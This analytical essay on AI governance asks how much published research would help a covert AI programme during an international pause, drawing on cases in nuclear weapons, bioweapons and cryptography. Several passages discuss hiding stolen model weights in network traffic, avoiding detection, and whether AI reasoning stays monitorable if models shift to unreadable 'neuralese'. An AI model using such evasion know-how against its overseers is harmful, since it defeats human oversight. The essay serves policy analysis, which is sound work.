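Weights are also easier to protect because there are so many of them. A researcher can remember the design of a model but not a trillion numbers. Under the limit of 1 megabyte a second, a few megabytes of code get through in seconds, whereas a terabyte of weights takes about 12 days.

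Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten, writing that getting the weights out over the network would take decades. At the full rate, a 20-year transfer would carry about 630 terabytes. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about two-thirds of a terabyte at one byte each, so transferring them would take eight days. A model would need to be more than 900 times larger for the limit alone to make the transfer last 20 years.

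The claim is easier to defend with some further assumptions. Models of the 2030s may be much larger than DeepSeek-V3. Other people would also be using the bandwidth, and anyone could inspect a copy of the outgoing traffic, so a thief would have to disguise the weights. Stealing DeepSeek-V3 would take 21 years if the thief could hide the weights in a thousandth of the traffic, but only two years if the thief could use a hundredth. The protection therefore depends heavily on somebody noticing the disguised data, and the bandwidth limit gives them more time to do so.

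The limit doesn't cover every way out. New weights have to go from the R&D data centres to the inference data centres over a fast connection, and the inference data centres need far more than a megabyte a second to serve customers worldwide. Their security relies on checking that everything they send out is the output of an approved model. Even if that check works perfectly, a covert team can collect the outputs and use them for distillation. The leak fractions don't include this because they count only algorithms.

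### The case for openness

The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency because it fears poor regulation more than it fears covert projects. Under Plan A, the two governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, when a risk is worth taking and which lines of research to forbid. If the research is secret, the only experts who know enough to advise them work for the companies they regulate. Showing the research to rival companies and academics would help, since competitors have good reason to report each other's recklessness. Publishing it would let anyone check the companies' claims and let far more people do alignment research on the latest models.

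Openness should also weaken the incentive to develop dangerous methods. Today's reasoning models work in readable text, which lets people monitor them. A company might get a more capable model by having it reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. If rivals could copy the method at once, the company would lose the ability to monitor its model and gain little. Some critics think this underestimates the advantage of moving first. They are probably right that some incentive would remain, but a head start is less useful if competitors can read the code on the first day.

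Publication would make it harder for a company or government to disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work at a declared data centre. The cheater could learn what a small team of auditors usually checks, but could hardly predict what thousands of outsiders would do with the logs. Publication therefore helps against cheating at declared sites, though it also gives more information to programmes at hidden sites.

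In an essay in Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher argues for openness from experience of working without it. METR had spent months asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their AI systems. Every question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what METR could publish. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they could finally talk to more of their peers, they heard many considerations they had missed.

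The essay concedes that total transparency is a lot to ask, because the United States would lose part of its lead and companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets. The author expects the world to settle for independent auditing with more limited access, which is METR's own line of work, and thinks this could achieve a lot. But outsiders would be less able to tell whether they can trust the systems than they would be under total transparency.

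The AI Futures Project itself raises another objection. A company that had to publish all its results might avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its models misbehave. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see such results. Under total transparency, the objection is less serious because outsiders could run the tests themselves, though company staff often know best where to look.

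Nobody can take back a published method. If total transparency turned out to be a mistake, governments could close the databases, but the covert team would keep everything it had copied. It might also be able to use new methods to improve open-weight models already in circulation. This fits badly with Plan A's principle of reversibility, since destroying the data centres would not remove the knowledge.

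### What MIRI would ban

MIRI's proposal is to stop most of the research that could leak. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Article VIII lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to get there
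- methods for training across scattered sites that would allow development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The list includes chip research partly because a hidden data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be harder to find. The article sets no minimum scale, so it covers experiments on a single machine. It also applies to approaches to AI other than machine learning.

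Under the draft, a new international body, the Research Controls division, would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" or "banned". Controlled research could go ahead under monitoring. States would have to prevent banned research, and they could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The division would decide where the line between the two categories falls and could move it later. Article VIII contains no general ban on publishing controlled research, so depending on that line, a covert team might still find some useful new papers.

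Research on particular applications is exempt as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Such work could still produce a technique that also improves general models, and the researchers might not realise this at first.

Article IX requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries to the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative. Article X obliges the agreement's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The two governments best able to exploit an accidental breakthrough in secret would therefore learn of it, even though the public might not. Some of Plan A's critics would limit sensitive methods to security-cleared researchers and station American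 and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, but this proposal has the same problem. If the ban works, there should be few accidental discoveries to report.

MIRI's ban would restrict freedom more than limits on chips would. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Restrictions on AI research would raise the same legal problem and could make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI is. A ban would also be hard to verify, since a small project needs only a few people and ordinary computers. But an effective ban would deny a covert programme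 most of the 3.9-fold gain in the example of slow, fully open research.

### Publishing only the safety findings

A compromise would be to publish what researchers learn about safety and keep their other methods secret. This is fairly easy for test results, because a laboratory can report that a model helped its testers design a weapon, or lied to them, without explaining how it built the model. Laboratories can also report how much of their research they have handed over to AI without revealing their methods. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds the existing evidence on this insufficient and argues that well-designed transparency could improve it. Publishing safety findings would still show a covert team which capabilities were within reach.

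Safety findings are much harder to separate from findings that make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training, began largely as alignment research and turned language models into useful assistants. The AI Futures Project describes a hypothetical architecture that learns from less data and is also easier to interpret. Publishing it would give a covert team a more efficient model, but withholding it would prevent safety researchers elsewhere from using it and the public from checking a safety case that depends on it. MIRI's Article VIII has no separate exemption for alignment research, so the Research Controls division would have to decide such cases one by one.

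METR's experience also counts against selective publication. Somebody has to decide in advance which facts bear on safety, and METR found that it couldn't predict what would turn out to matter. The people who decide may have interests of their own. Under filtered transparency, for example, each government approves the reports, so either could remove an embarrassing finding by saying it revealed too much about methods.

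Selective publication might add little secrecy. The AI Futures Project expects algorithms to leak from a guarded site mainly through what its staff remember, whatever the public reports contain. Selective publication would do most to slow private groups and countries that have no researchers at the site. A covert American or Chinese programme could ask its own country's researchers about the algorithms when they came home.

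## How much does isolation slow research?

Isolation can mean losing access to others' work or being unable to share one's own. A covert team could still read most published research, but it couldn't tell anyone what it found. The best historical evidence concerns scientists who lost access, and how much their research suffered indicates how much the public literature would help a covert programme. The programme would slow down mainly because it couldn't share its own findings, and that effect is harder to study.

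### Scientists who lost the journals

The First World War cut most scientific contact between the Allies and the Central Powers, and Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, checked the arrival stamps in Harvard's library. One German chemistry journal took 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. Each side's citations of the other's recent work soon fell by about 85 per cent relative to its citations of home research. This was probably because scientists no longer knew what the other side was doing, since citations of the enemy's pre-war work didn't fall disproportionately.

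Iaria and colleagues measured the effect of isolation on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the enemy's leading research with fields that had relied on their own country's. Before the First World War, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to the Central countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 33 per cent fewer papers a year in top journals, relative to the biologists. Italian physicists, who had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, had an estimated loss of 55 per cent compared with a field that used only leading research from home.

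Access to the very best work mattered most. Relying on the enemy's top 1 per cent of research had about twice the effect of relying on its top 3 per cent. In absolute terms, scientists with above-median output lost 5 to 15 times as much as those below the median, though they had more output to lose. A covert programme with hand-picked staff would therefore probably benefit a lot from the public literature.

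War disrupts research in many other ways, but the results held up when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they controlled for war deaths. A bigger difficulty in applying the study to a covert programme is that these scientists lost conferences and personal contact as well as journals. A covert team would keep the journals but lose most of the contact, and the study can't show how much of the 33 per cent was due to each loss. By 1927 the German chemistry journal was reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, but the scientists who had depended on enemy research still hadn't recovered their relative output by 1930. This is weak evidence that contact mattered, since they may just have fallen too far behind.

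### Cheaper books

From 1942 the United States made German research easier to get through the Book Republication Program, which let American publishers reprint German science books without the copyright owners' consent. The books' average price fell by 25 per cent. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) traced citations to 334 of these books in chemistry and mathematics.

To separate the effect of cheaper books from the general growth of American science, they compared English-language citations with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages, who didn't benefit directly. They also compared the German books with Swiss ones, which publishers couldn't reprint because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons, they estimated that English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67 per cent. The absolute increase was small, at 0.202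 citations per book per year according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021), which summarises the published version of the study.

More citations to a book don't necessarily mean more science, since authors might otherwise have cited something else. Biasi and Moser also looked at other outcomes. Patents that used knowledge from the reprinted books increased by 15 per cent, and universities within 25 miles of a copy produced more new mathematics PhDs than universities further away. But the benefits came slowly. Library cards show that scientists began borrowing the books around 1946 and that first loans peaked around 1955.

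Much of the gain came from poorer institutions. By 1956 the reprinted books had reached both rich and poor libraries, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. A state-backed covert programme would be more like the rich institutions, since it could afford the literature anyway.

Cheaper books helped mathematicians, who need little more than pen and paper, much more than chemists, who also need laboratories. AI research is mostly like chemistry, because a team needs chips to use a new method. There are exceptions, such as the quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took almost no computation to develop. But a covert team with few chips should generally get less out of the same papers than a team with many.

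### Who loses when an invention is secret?

In July 1940 Congress gave the US patent office the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An order also suspended the patent application, and from 1941 violators risked two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that the office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, covering about one application in 25. It lifted most of them together in November 1945.

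This mass release made it possible to compare long and short periods of secrecy. A secrecy order delayed patents on inventions filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years, but hardly delayed those filed in 1945. Gross compared secret patents with open ones in the same class and filing year to see whether later inventors cited patents less if they had stayed secret longer. Among patents from outside the government's wartime research contractors, secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, and received roughly 1.65 times as many citations. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years later, after which the difference faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived the patent system of a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the original ideas. However, patents didn't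 list their citations until 1947, so the study misses any earlier follow-on work.

These citations measure the loss to outsiders. When Gross counted only citations from the owners' own later patents, the effect disappeared. A company under a secrecy order still knew how its invention worked and could keep improving it, but its competitors could not build on it. Gross also found no detectable effect on follow-on work from the government contractors' inventions, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to tell trusted people, such as military suppliers.

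The result for owners' own patents is the closest evidence here of what a covert team would lose by keeping its results to itself, and it suggests that the loss could be small. But the comparison is rough, because the orders covered individual inventions at firms that otherwise worked in the open, hired normally and talked to customers about their other products. A programme that has to hide its existence would be much more isolated.

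Firms that had a large share of their patent applications ordered secret were more likely to stop patenting in those technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without a government research contract. They had paid for research and then couldn't sell the results, so they had reason to invest in something else. That reason wouldn't apply to a covert programme, because the state would be paying for the work.

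A covert team would also lose the improvements that outsiders might have made to its discoveries. When DeepSeek publishes a method, researchers elsewhere can improve it and DeepSeek can read their papers. The loss is probably modest for a small covert team in a large, active field, since most useful ideas will come from other people anyway.

### Costs inside the team

None of these studies looks inside a secret organisation, so the case for most internal costs rests on argument.

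Secrecy makes recruitment harder. A covert programme can't advertise and can approach only people it trusts to keep quiet. Those who join then have to stop publishing without anyone wondering why. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that measures against spies can also drive scientists away. This is plausible, but it isn't an estimate of how much worse the recruits would be. A state that can direct scientists to secret work may lose much less than one that has to persuade them.

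AI might reduce the number of people a covert programme needs. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical laboratory that gives AI systems much of its work, especially that of junior staff, and moves the displaced employees to other projects to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. The AI systems can't leave the building, and the laboratory can monitor everything they do and erase their memories. This would make secrecy much easier if the systems were good enough. But they would need chips to run on, and a covert programme would have few to spare.

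A secret team also gets no outside criticism. Nobody else tries to replicate its results, and no users report faults. METR's staff had a milder form of this problem while only a few of them could discuss their evidence. The lack of criticism may do fairly little harm to research that only aims to make models more capable, because a team can run public benchmarks in private and see whether a new method helps. Mistakes about safety are harder to catch this way, since a model can score well and still behave badly in situations that nobody thought to test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* likewise argues that secrecy may make AI more dangerous by making systems more opaque. A covert programme might therefore lose little speed but run a much higher risk of an accident.

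Managers can limit leaks by dividing the staff into compartments, groups that may not discuss their work with each other. Among 200 researchers there are 19,900 possible pairs, but dividing them into ten groups of 20 leaves only 1,900 pairs who can talk. Nobody knows beforehand which of the lost conversations would have been useful, although most would never have happened anyway, and a manager who sees every group's work can pass on the important findings. The wartime contractors' results suggest that a fairly large trusted circle can keep secrets from outsiders without holding back follow-on work, although Gross didn't measure how freely the contractors talked.

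Compartments also lead to duplicated work, because two groups may test the same idea without knowing it. The covert team may spend months on something that an outside laboratory is about to publish, though it can avoid some of this duplication by waiting for the paper. The honest parties can't read the covert team's results, so they may have to repeat all of its work.

Limits on equipment are easier to quantify. Buying chips in bulk may expose a covert programme, so it has to work with fewer. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* points out that a fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, even if AI does all the research. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, a little less than the rate used earlier, a team with a thousand H100e could run about 30 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, with no computing power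 left to train its main model. Forethought also notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, which would let the team do more with the same chips. This limit comes from having few chips, whether or not the team is secret, so counting it as an effect of isolation too would count it twice.

### The closed laboratories

The leading AI companies seem to show that developers can do very well without sharing their research. They publish little about how they train their best models, and open-weight developers are still months behind them. Like a covert programme, these companies read what everyone else publishes and keep their most valuable methods secret.

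The comparison shows that a developer can withhold its methods and still make very fast progress, but not that a hidden team could do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit openly and can tell candidates what they will be working on. Their employees can meet other researchers and change jobs, taking some of what they know with them. Customers use the models every day and find faults that the developers missed, and their payments help pay for enormous amounts of computing power. A covert programme would have none of these advantages, though a generous state budget might replace the customers' payments.

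OpenAI became secretive only after GPT-3, so it built part of its lead while it was still fairly open. Companies with a lead have more to hide, so secrecy may be more a result of success than a cause of it.

Secrecy can also help a company stay ahead without making its own research any faster. Gross suggests that restrictions on information may benefit established firms, which see less of their rivals' work but also face less competition from rivals building on theirs. A closed laboratory might progress a little more slowly than it would in an open field and still keep a larger lead, if its secrecy slows its rivals more. This would help a covert programme overtake others, but it would not help the programme reach a dangerous capability sooner.

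### How large a slowdown is plausible?

The evidence is too uncertain to give a single figure for how much slower a secret team would be than one working openly with equally good staff, the same chips and the same access to public research. Gross's finding on owners' own patents is compatible with no slowdown.

The First World War gives a rough idea of how much isolation can slow research. If scientists' output falls by 33 per cent, they need 1.5 times as long to write the same number of papers, and if it falls by 55 per cent, they need 2.2 times as long. Scientists in the war lost both the enemy's recent literature and contact with enemy scientists, whereas a covert team could still read the literature. Lack of outside contact alone would therefore probably reduce the team's speed by less than half.

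A reasonable estimate is that a well-run programme would work at between half speed and full speed in isolation. This is a judgement based on old and indirect evidence, and counts of papers and patents may be a poor guide to progress in AI. Strict compartments or weak recruits could make the programme slower still, but neither study measures their effect. A shortage of chips would slow it further and could easily matter more than isolation.

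The range assumes that other people keep publishing, but they would mostly stop under a full halt that held. American biochemists lost timely access to the source of about a third of the leading research they cited, but they could still read new work from Britain and their own country. A covert team under a halt would have to produce nearly all the new work itself, so it could progress at well below half the speed of a team in an open, active field.

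## What did earlier secret programmes gain from open science?

The First World War cut some scientists off from foreign research against their will, but governments have since deliberately hidden whole research programmes while reading whatever others published. Five cases from the 1940s to the 1990s give some idea of what a secret programme can take from the open literature, what it has to steal or discover for itself, and how other countries find out about it.

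### A bomb design from the library

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. Its staff called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the heavily censored records.

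To keep its own secrets out of the experiment, the laboratory required the physicists to avoid classified information and to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert's reaction could give away an answer. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined them the next year. Dobson and Selden finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years, and it had a "hypothetical test" the following April. They learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

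The physicists had far fewer colleagues than the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, and much less experience. But they knew from the start that a bomb could be built, and they could read two decades of published research in ordinary physics and engineering. DeepSeek may have had similar help when OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked.

This result has several limitations. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They worked inside a weapons laboratory and reported some possible leaks of information there. Nobody built the device, so the conclusion that it would have worked is expert opinion. The open literature took them only to roughly where Los Alamos had been in 1945. They thought their design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

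A paper design also leaves out the hardest part of making a bomb, which is producing the nuclear material. The experiment's cost estimate for the plants was about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, likewise describes getting the material as the hardest step, and design and assembly as relatively simple. The physicists had therefore shown that a small team could do the easier work of designing a bomb from library sources.

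### The journals go quiet

Georgy Flyorov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover a new form of nuclear fission shortly before the war. In 1942, while serving in the army, he looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared. American physicists had begun withholding them in 1940. Flyorov concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one, as The New York Review of Books recounts in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

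Flyorov could draw this conclusion because physicists in several countries had been publishing on fission just before the war, and he knew the field well enough to expect more papers. If fission research had been secret from the start, he would have had no gap in the journals to notice.

The reviewer thinks it unclear whether Flyorov's letter made a difference by itself. The missing papers had made him suspicious, but the government had better evidence from its spies, who had been reporting on British and American work since soon after the German invasion of June 1941. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, these reports changed the Kremlin's view that nobody could develop an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. In September 1942 the government ordered physicists to resume work on uranium and to report within about six months on whether a bomb was possible. Flyorov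 came back from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Even this evidence produced only a small programme. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading for more support, in a letter that the Wilson Center, an American research institute, has published. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but he made the bomb a top industrial priority only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

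Eight days earlier, the US government had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It described the project's organisation and general science but left out the design of the weapon. Soviet officials soon had it translated. A reader could learn which broad approaches had worked and avoid spending money on some of the dead ends.

Espionage gave the Soviet bomb project much more than open science did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the project a year or two. A more precise estimate is difficult because the Soviet Union had excellent physicists of its own. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a US Air Force Academy report based on Russian publications, traces the project's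 scientific foundation to their pre-war research.

The Soviet government still had to build an industry. The project employed hundreds of thousands of people in the late 1940s, including construction workers, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. It had a stolen design and knew that the design worked, but it was no faster than the Manhattan Project, which had neither advantage. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, after four years as a top priority, whereas the Manhattan Project had needed about three. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was recovering from a ruinous war.

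American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test within days, and President Truman announced the news in September. In July, the CIA had still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. American officials knew the project existed but badly misjudged its progress. Historians could study the project properly only after the Cold War, when, as Holloway wrote in 1996, Russian archives and former participants became accessible.

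### Twenty years in breach of a treaty

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest precedent for a covert breach of a pause agreement. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, while already violating it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a very large new programme to between 1969 and 1971. The programme ran for more than 20 years, until President Boris Yeltsin ended it in 1992. The convention provided for no inspections. Baker counts only two major agreements since 1945, outside nuclear arms control, that had verification requirements, and this convention is not one of them.

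The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the effort had stagnated. Western molecular biology, published in open journals, revived it. One Soviet scientist recalled being alerted to important developments in biology by a November 1969 paper in *Nature* and by the news that Congress was giving geneticists $10 million.

Soviet biologists could read such papers, yet they were far behind the West, partly because the state had for decades supported Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics. They needed money and laboratories to catch up. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, seems to have seen weapons as the way to get them. Former weapons scientists described him as the programme's most influential advocate, though several said he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted power and funds for science. The open literature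 therefore supplied methods and also gave Ovchinnikov the argument that the Soviet Union had to apply this new biology to weapons because the United States probably would.

The Soviet programme also seems to have used documents that the United States had declassified in the 1970s from its own abandoned programme. The American government reclassified many of them in 2001 but couldn't recall copies that had circulated for decades. This account comes from *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of a much longer book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas.

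The Soviet scientists had to work out the weapons applications themselves, and not all of their plans succeeded. Almost nothing is publicly known about what espionage contributed to the science.

Publication also failed to reassure the Soviet side. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and journalists had watched its stocks being destroyed. But the KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still developing such weapons. In 1970 an American army journal had published an article about possible future biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers would have read this as official policy, because a similar article in the Soviet Union would almost always have had official approval. The United States had made things worse with a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a secret programme.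 MIRI's authors expect similar mutual suspicion under an AI halt, and openness may do less to remove it than one would hope.

Other governments struggled to find out what was happening. American intelligence looked for suspicious studies in Soviet biology and medicine, but its information from the 1970s was meagre and often dubious, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 aroused suspicion, which Soviet officials deflected by blaming contaminated meat. The first defector from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in 1989, seventeen years after the convention opened for signature. Yeltsin publicly admitted the breach in 1992, but Russian officials have since returned to denying it.

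The Soviet programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was illegal. A covert AI programme would have the same reason for extra secrecy and the same weakness, since it would depend on everyone who knew about it staying loyal.

### Secret mathematicians who got there first

Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, is the best field to search for secret researchers who were ahead of everyone else. Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people needed to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. Armed forces found these keys hard to distribute. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way round the problem, as he describes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

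Ellis got the idea from a wartime Bell Telephone report about a telephone line on which the listener adds noise to hide the speaker's voice, then subtracts it. The listener needs no secret from the speaker, because he knows what noise he added. Ellis saw that written messages could be protected in a similar way. The recipient chooses a random number, converts it into a second number by a process that is very hard to reverse, and sends that openly to the sender. The sender uses the second number to encipher a message that only someone with the original number can read.

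In 1970 Ellis proved that such a system was possible in principle, but he couldn't make it practical. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, which the sender uses to encipher the message. Deciphering it requires the primes, which are extremely difficult to recover from the product if they are large enough. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers in public.

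Outside researchers rediscovered all of this within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the method of agreeing on a key, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's system, now called RSA. None of them knew in 1976 and 1977 that GCHQ had already made these discoveries.

IBM researchers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. By 1974 they knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker enciphers pairs of messages that differ in a known way and follows how the difference passes through the cipher. The unknown key cancels out of the difference at an important step, so after enough pairs the attacker can begin to deduce the key. The team designed DES to resist this attack and published the cipher, but kept the reasons for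 its design secret.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the DES designers, explains why they kept the reasons for their design secret. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, they decided that publishing those reasons would reveal an attack called differential cryptanalysis and weaken the country's advantage in cryptography. Biham and Shamir later developed the attack independently and published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). They could break a weakened version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full version was much harder to break, because an attacker would have needed more than a thousand trillion bytes of chosen text.

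The table gives the length of each lead, from the date of the secret work to the first open publication.

| Idea | Secret work | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | January 1970 | June 1976 | over 6 years |
| A practical system using large primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | over 3 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |
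| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |

The three-month figure is too low, because Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it. GCHQ also did not anticipate a different family of public-key systems that Ralph Merkle and Hellman developed in 1977, though these turned out to be weak.

Still, a few people in two secret groups were years ahead of open science in work that needed little equipment. Ellis describes professional cryptographers as working in closed communities large enough to maintain quality, so these people weren't completely isolated. The open field was also very small in the early 1970s. It would be harder to keep a sixteen-year lead over the thousands of researchers who now work on AI.

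Outsiders learned of these leads from the people who had held them. GCHQ did not make its priority public until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. With DES, outsiders could tell from what was missing that there was a secret, as Flyorov had from missing publications. Flyorov guessed correctly what the secret was, but some people suspected that the DES designers were keeping quiet about a weakness they had built in, when in fact they were hiding a strength.

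### Preparing to resume

A state can also prepare for the end of a pause without breaking it. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban. The moratorium was informal, had no inspections and covered only explosions, so their laboratories could continue to design weapons.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. Over the next two months it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion in history. President Kennedy said the following March that the Soviet Union had been preparing secretly for many months. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but didn't begin its own large series in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months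 after that test. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos had also secretly carried out experiments with nuclear yields so small that officials didn't count them as tests.

Open science made little difference here, because both sides kept their most important results secret. The Soviet advantage came from preparation. Under an AI halt that banned only large training runs, a state could similarly write code, collect data and plan experiments while obeying the rules, then start its runs at once if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's research ban would prohibit some of this preparation.

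The eight months were not decisive, since in August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. But both sides already had large arsenals. A similar head start could matter more if only a couple of months separated expert-level AI from superintelligence, as in the default trajectory of *AI 2040*.

### How well do these cases fit AI?

| Case | Open literature | Espionage | Secret work | Time taken | How outsiders learned |
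|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | General science, and knowing that a bomb works | None allowed | A paper design | 3 years | Declassified records |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Pre-war physics and the Smyth Report | A detailed American design | An industry to make the material | 7 years, 4 as a top priority | Particles from the first test |
| Soviet biological weapons | Molecular biology and declassified documents | Little known | Weapons applications | Over 20 years without an end product that settled the matter | Defectors, then Yeltsin |
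| Cryptography | Ordinary mathematics | None known | New methods | Leads of months to 16 years | The researchers and their agencies |
| Test moratorium | Little | Little known | Preparations for new tests | Many months | The announcement and the tests |

In the nuclear cases, people learned a great deal from reading, but this did little to help them get nuclear material, which was the main obstacle. The comparable obstacle in AI is getting chips, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can count. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than problems that nuclear inspectors have managed. But nuclear material is unusually easy to track because it gives off radiation. A published algorithm may also let an AI developer use fewer chips, while a bomb-maker still needs nuclear material after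 reading more papers.

Methods are also much easier to copy in AI. The Soviet engineers had a detailed design but still spent years building plants, whereas a covert AI team with the right hardware can run a model the day it downloads it. Frank, the Livermore designer, argued that stolen documents might convey basic facts about a weapon but that understanding was much harder to transfer. That is still partly true of AI, as the problems with training large models show, but published code needs less explanation than a blueprint because it includes many of the practical details that a blueprint leaves out. A covert AI programme would therefore probably gain more from published work than the nuclear cases suggest.

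The bomb programmes also make detection look too easy. Aircraft could detect a successful bomb test, but they couldn't detect a covert team training and testing a model. In this respect AI is more like the biological programme, whose laboratories did work that looked similar to legitimate research. Unlike that programme, however, AI research needs a large stock of specialised equipment. How much this helps detection depends on how many chips the covert team needs and how well it can hide them.

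Cryptography is the better guide to ideas that need hardly any chips, like some in Barnett's catalogue. A secret programme could gain a lead of several years on such ideas. This seems less likely under Plan A, where many researchers would work openly on the same problems, than under a halt. A halt would make the field more like cryptography in the early 1970s, because few open researchers would be left to rediscover a secret method.

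Flyorov's inference would be hard to repeat. If publication were normal, as under Plan A, inspectors might notice a group of experts who suddenly stopped writing. But a state could have its covert researchers keep publishing minor papers, and the leading companies already withhold so much that inspectors would learn little if they stopped publishing. Under a halt, almost everyone in the field would stop publishing at once, for a legal reason.

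The covert team could likewise draw inferences from what the honest parties stop publishing. If a regulator withdrew papers on one promising method, the withdrawal would show every reader which method to investigate. A ban on a whole area of research would reveal less, which is an argument for broad restrictions, but it would also stop more harmless work.

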